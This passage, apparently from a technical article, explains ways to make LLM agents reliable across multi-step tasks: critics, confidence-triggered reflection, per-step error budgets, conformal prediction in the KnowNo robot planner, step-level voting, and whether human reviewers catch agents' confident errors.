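The critic helped only in ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed. Even there, only Qwen's gain of 2.8 points was statistically significant, and choosing the best of four versions probably inflates it. A high failure rate didn't guarantee that the critic would help, since Qwen failed 81% of the GAIA tasks and the critic still made it worse.

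On HotpotQA, all the harm came from interruptions at the first two steps, in runs where the agent would otherwise have succeeded straight away. After a single action was undone, the agent would often abandon a correct answer and start searching, which triggered more interruptions. For Qwen, no cut-off between 40% and 90% did better than never interrupting the agent. A rule that blocked interruptions before the sixth step scored 53%, about the same as the critic's 54% at its best cut-off.

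Vasudev and colleagues also calculated that a perfect critic, interrupting only the HotpotQA runs that would otherwise fail, would raise success by 4 to 8 points. Running the agent twice and always picking the better result would add 7 to 11 points. Choosing between finished runs can't make either one worse, but it requires someone or something to recognise the better result, and it suits only tasks that an agent can safely do twice, which excludes sending refunds.

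They recommend trying an intervention on 50 to 100 tasks before deploying it. In their ALFWorld pilot, Qwen failed 89% of the time, and the critic turned 12% of failures into successes and 56% of successes into failures. At those rates, the critic helps only when Qwen fails more than 82% of the time, so their rule predicted an improvement. For the pilot itself, this test is the same arithmetic as checking whether the success rate rose. The rule can also be used to estimate what would happen on easier or harder tasks, if the critic's two rates stayed the same. Because so few pilot runs succeeded, the estimate of how often the critic turns successes into failures is rough.

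### Reflecting when confidence drops

An agent can also reconsider an action before taking it, so that nothing needs undoing. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, had an agent state its confidence and the reason for any doubt with every action. Both stay in its memory, where later steps can use them. If confidence falls below a cut-off, usually between 0.8 and 1, the agent reflects. It drafts three new proposals, each addressing the doubt it has just described, and gives every distinct action a score:

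score of an action = sum of the confidences of the proposals that chose it ÷ number of proposals

Suppose two of the refund agent's three proposals are to search again, with confidence 0.9 and 0.8, and the third is to pay, with confidence 0.95. Searching scores 0.57 and paying scores 0.32, so the agent searches. The agent normally sees only the latest part of the run's history, but if the best score is below the cut-off, it loads the full history and reflects once more.

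| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No reflection | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Reflection without a confidence trigger | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Several samples and a vote | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Doubts kept in memory only | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Reflection below the cut-off only | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| Both | 74.3% | 42.9% |

The full method raised success by 10.7 points in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and 13.6 in WebShop, a simulated shop. More than half of each gain came from sampling several answers and voting, which doesn't use confidence. The fairest measure of the confidence trigger and the written doubts is therefore their gain over voting alone, which is about five points in ALFWorld and six in WebShop.

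The paper reports that in ALFWorld the method corrected 14.3% of the baseline's failures and spoiled 3.6% of its successes. These must be shares of all games, because the difference between them is exactly the 10.7-point gain. That means the method corrected 39% of the failures and spoiled 6% of the successes. By the formula of Vasudev and colleagues, reflection like this would help overall whenever an agent fails more than about 13% of the time, compared with a threshold of 82% for their critic in the same simulation. Reconsidering an action before taking it may be much less disruptive than interrupting afterwards, but the two studies also used different models and step limits.

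Reflection takes extra computation even when it does no harm. Raising the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.95 added little accuracy and a lot of computation, because the agent began to double-check trivial steps. At lower cut-offs, reflection sometimes ended futile loops early, which saved enough computation to offset the extra calls.

Reflection can also make overconfidence worse. Confidence rose after reflection in both successful and failed runs, but it often rose more in the failed ones. If reflection leads an agent to a bad plan, the agent will then carry a high confidence score forward in its memory, so the trigger won't fire again.

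A trigger for checking, asking or stopping can only be as reliable as the confidence estimate it uses. In this study, confidence stated at the end of ALFWorld runs separated successes from failures very well, with an AUROC of 0.91 even for the plain agent, but a trigger has to work during the run. On simulated customer service, Oh and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.69 for stated confidence averaged over the run. An agent may also have a useful signal and fail to act on it. Lin and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark in which robots tended to carry out instructions despite signs that they should have stopped, a tendency termed "yes-man syndrome" in the benchmark's title.

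### Dividing an error budget

Triggers apply to one step at a time, but a shop cares about the whole run. One way to connect the two is to limit the run's chance of failure and divide that limit among the steps. If a ten-step chain may fail at most 5% of the time, an equal split allows each step a 0.5% chance of failure. The total then stays within 5% however the failures are related, by the earlier limit for dependent steps.

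This precaution is barely stricter than necessary if the failures are independent, because the run would then fail 4.9% of the time, just under the limit. If all ten steps always fail together, the run fails only 0.5% of the time, and the shop has made each step ten times more reliable than necessary.

The shares don't have to be equal. If finding the order is much harder than the other nine steps, the shop could allow it 3.2% and each of the others 0.2%, which still adds up to 5%.

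Control engineers use the same idea, called chance-constrained control, to keep vehicles away from obstacles. Suppose a drone flies past a wall in ten time steps, and its total chance of hitting the wall must not exceed 5%. Engineers model its position error as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the planner splits the risk equally, each step gets 0.5%, and the planned path must stay 2.58 metres from the wall. If the drone must pass through a gap at one step, the planner can give that step 4.1% of risk and the others 0.1% each. The required distance then falls to 1.74 metres in the gap and rises to 3.09 metres elsewhere.

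The guarantee holds only if the error model is accurate. If the real standard deviation is 1.5 metres, a margin of 2.58 metres allows a 4.3% chance of collision per step instead of 0.5%. The upper limit on the risk for the whole flight is then 43%, and if the errors were independent the actual risk would be about 36%. The planner would still report 5%. An agent's overconfidence has the same effect. If each of the refund agent's ten steps has a stated failure risk of 0.5% but a true risk of 2%, the run may fail up to 20% of the time.

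A shop can measure how often a step fails instead of trusting the agent's own estimate, but confirming a low failure rate takes many cases. To show with 95% confidence that a step fails less than 0.5% of the time, the shop would have to check about 600 cases and find no errors.

Long chains leave each step a very small budget, only 0.05% with 100 steps. Adding up the risks also becomes more wasteful when failures overlap, as they do when a drone that is off course at one moment is still off course at the next. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier robot planners that added up risks this way as too conservative. Its own planner, KnowNo, avoids the sum by using conformal prediction to calibrate whole runs.

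### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction uses a model's confidence scores, even badly calibrated ones, to build a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For example, a shop processing refunds could require the set to contain the right order 90% of the time.

The shop begins with 99 past emails for which staff know the right order. For each email, the model gives a probability to every order the customer has made, and the shop records the probability given to the right one. It then sorts the recorded probabilities and takes the tenth lowest, say 30%, as its cut-off.

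When a new email arrives, the set contains every order with a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives 92% to one order and 8% to another, only one order qualifies, so the agent proceeds. If it gives 55% and 45%, both qualify, so the agent asks for help.

The guarantee holds if the new email comes from the same source as the old ones, because the probability of its right order is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The set misses the right order only if that probability is among the ten lowest, which happens 10% of the time. For N past cases and an allowed error rate ε, the cut-off is the kth lowest probability, where k is (N + 1) × ε rounded down.

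This argument doesn't require the model's confidence to be accurate. An overconfident model often gives the right order a very low probability, which lowers the cut-off, so more wrong orders qualify and the agent asks more often. As long as the conditions hold, the harm from a bad model is extra questions.

The 90% is an average over possible collections of past cases. A shop that happened to draw 99 easy emails would set its cut-off too high. With 99 cases, the actual rate is typically within about three percentage points of the target. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and tightened the cut-off so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of possible collections.

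### KnowNo and guarantees for a whole run

KnowNo uses uncertainty to decide when a robot that follows instructions in everyday language, such as "place the bowl in the microwave", should ask for help. If there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal, a wrong guess could start a fire. A language model, PaLM 2, writes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option. If more than one option passes the confidence cut-off, a person chooses.

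The original argument fails for tasks with several steps because what the robot sees at each step depends on what it did before. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a complete run as one case. They score each calibration run by the lowest probability the model gave to the right action at any step, so a run with probabilities of 90%, 40% and 85% scores 40%. They set the cut-off from these scores, and the robot applies it at every step of a new run.

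If the lowest probability in the new run is above the cut-off, all the others are too, so the set contains the right action at every step. One guarantee therefore covers the entire run, and the allowed risk does not need to be divided among the steps.

Longer runs still have more steps at which the model could give the right action a low probability. Suppose that probability falls below a 30% cut-off in one step out of fifty, independently. This happens at least once in 8% of four-step runs but in 33% of twenty-step runs. To keep the same guarantee over twenty steps, the cut-off must be lower, so the sets are larger and the robot asks for help more often.

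In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, some of which the instructions left out. Using KnowNo with a target of 75%, the robot completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It needed help in 58% of steps and 92% of runs, so it rarely finished a task alone. A simpler method that added up the model's uncorrected probabilities completed 72% of the tasks but needed more help, in 72% of steps and every run.

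### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to all cases together, including those in which the agent asked for help, so accuracy can be lower when the agent acts alone. Suppose the refund agent handles 100 emails, proceeding alone on 50 and asking about the other 50. If the right order is missing from ten sets, the method has met its 90% target. But if all ten belong to cases where the agent proceeded alone, a fifth of the unsupervised refunds are wrong. A shop that wants to limit unsupervised errors has to measure them separately.

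The guarantee also covers only the choice of action. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, KnowNo's plans were right 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks because its arm or vision sometimes failed. An agent whose database returns a stale record would have a similar problem. The guarantee also assumes that the person helping always picks the right option when it is among those offered.

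The guarantee requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases, and for agents this condition fails more often than any other. If the shop calibrates its cut-off on kettles and then starts selling concert tickets, the guarantee no longer applies. An agent's own actions can also cause a mismatch. Once customers learn that certain wording in an email gets a refund without questions, more of them will use that wording, including some whose claims are false.

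Calibrating each step separately can fail even if the customers stay the same. If staff corrected every mistake while collecting the calibration cases, the policy step always received the right order. In service it will sometimes receive the wrong one, which the calibration cases don't cover. KnowNo's whole-run method avoids this problem because it counts a run as a failure once any step goes wrong.

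Newer work tries to keep a guarantee while conditions change. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) learns a policy for coordinating agents and a cut-off together, aiming for the lowest cost at a reliability level the user sets. It uses online conformal prediction, which adjusts the cut-off as results come in. In a common version with a 10% target, the cut-off drops by 0.9 percentage points after every miss and rises by 0.1 after every success. These changes balance only when one case in ten is a miss, so the long-run error rate settles at 10% even if the customers change.

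That promise applies only over the long run, so the shop could still have a bad week. The shop also has to find out whether each decision was right, which can be difficult because a customer who receives too much money may never mention it.

Lin and colleagues describe another 2026 approach, pipeline conformal prediction, which sets the cut-offs for all stages of a fixed pipeline together so that one guarantee covers them all. This avoids adding up separate risks, but an agent that chooses its own next step doesn't have fixed stages.

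### Voting at every step

A system using conformal prediction meets its target by asking for help. Some chains are too long for that, so each step must be made more reliable by itself. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* did this by using voting to choose every move in the Towers of Hanoi. With 20 discs, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single mistake would have spoiled the solution.

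For each move, the system called a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, several times. Each call saw only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system kept sampling until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)

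If one vote in 1,000 is wrong, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of getting all the moves right, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. Increasing the lead by one vote cuts the error rate per step about a thousandfold, allowing a chain about a thousand times longer. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length. Even if one vote in ten is wrong, a lead of five is enough for a 90% chance of getting 1,000 steps right, eight for a million and eleven for a billion.

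The researchers required a lead of three votes and solved the whole puzzle without an error. Nearly all the cost came from the first three votes on each move, but one move took 18 rounds.

The formula assumes that votes on the same move are independent, but the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independence would predict. The system reduced these shared errors by discarding any response that was very long or wrongly formatted, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones.

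Voting lowers accuracy on a step where the model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one. If the right answer gets 40% of votes and one wrong answer gets 60%, a single vote is right 40% of the time, but requiring a lead of three votes lowers that to 23%. One such step is enough to ruin a long chain, as Pushkin and Abbé found in Checkers Jumping.

The puzzle was also unusually well suited to voting because the researchers supplied the strategy, every step had one right answer, and the software could compare answers exactly. When one call has to make many decisions, complete answers seldom match, and the computation needed for one answer to gain a lead grows exponentially with the number of decisions per call. A large software project has no obvious division into tiny steps whose answers a program can compare.

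Asking the customer would help the refund agent work out which order an ambiguous email refers to, but voting wouldn't, because every vote would be based on the same email.

### Whether people catch confident errors

Many of these methods end by passing the case to a person, so their value depends on how well that person does. Take the bank transfer from the start, where the agent is 80% confident and holding the refund back is worth 0. Suppose a review by staff costs 0.5 points. If the reviewer always finds the right order, review is worth 0.5. If the reviewer misses a share m of the wrong orders, it is worth

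0.5 − 2m

This reaches zero at m = 25%, so sending the case to a reviewer who approves more than a quarter of the agent's mistakes is worse than holding the refund back. In the research on learning to defer that Lin and colleagues summarise, the system passes on a case only when its own expected loss exceeds the reviewer's expected loss plus the cost of asking. A doubtful case should therefore stay with the agent if the reviewer would do no better.

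The studies above provide little evidence about how many mistakes human reviewers miss. Ren and colleagues assumed that the person always helps correctly, and left human error to future work. Vasudev and colleagues used another model as the critic, and Zhang and colleagues had the agent review itself. Zhang and colleagues warn that people may treat high stated confidence as a guarantee, but they did not test this.

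In the Tempe crash, a distracted operator failed to catch the system's error. But we can't tell from one crash how often supervision fails. Her task was also to watch for a rare emergency, which is different from reviewing a refund that an agent has flagged as doubtful.

KnowNo's design may help with flagged cases, because the person sees the competing options instead of one recommendation to approve. A staff member who reads "newer kettle, 55%; older kettle, 45%" at least knows what to check. An experiment with real reviewers would be needed to find out whether this reduces mistaken approvals.

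Confident errors are a more basic problem, because no one reviews them if only doubtful cases are sent to a person. In Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, the average confidence in Qwen's first wrong action was 86%, so a rule requiring help when confidence fell below 80% would probably have missed many of those mistakes.

A shop can find its refund agent's confident errors only by checking some of the refunds the agent is sure about, as well as the doubtful ones. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 confident refunds are wrong. Checking 50 at random would catch one of them on average, which prevents little harm. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% are wrong, staff would have to check about 150 and find no errors. The shop could also use the checked refunds to recalibrate the agent at high confidence, which it can't do with reviews of doubtful cases.
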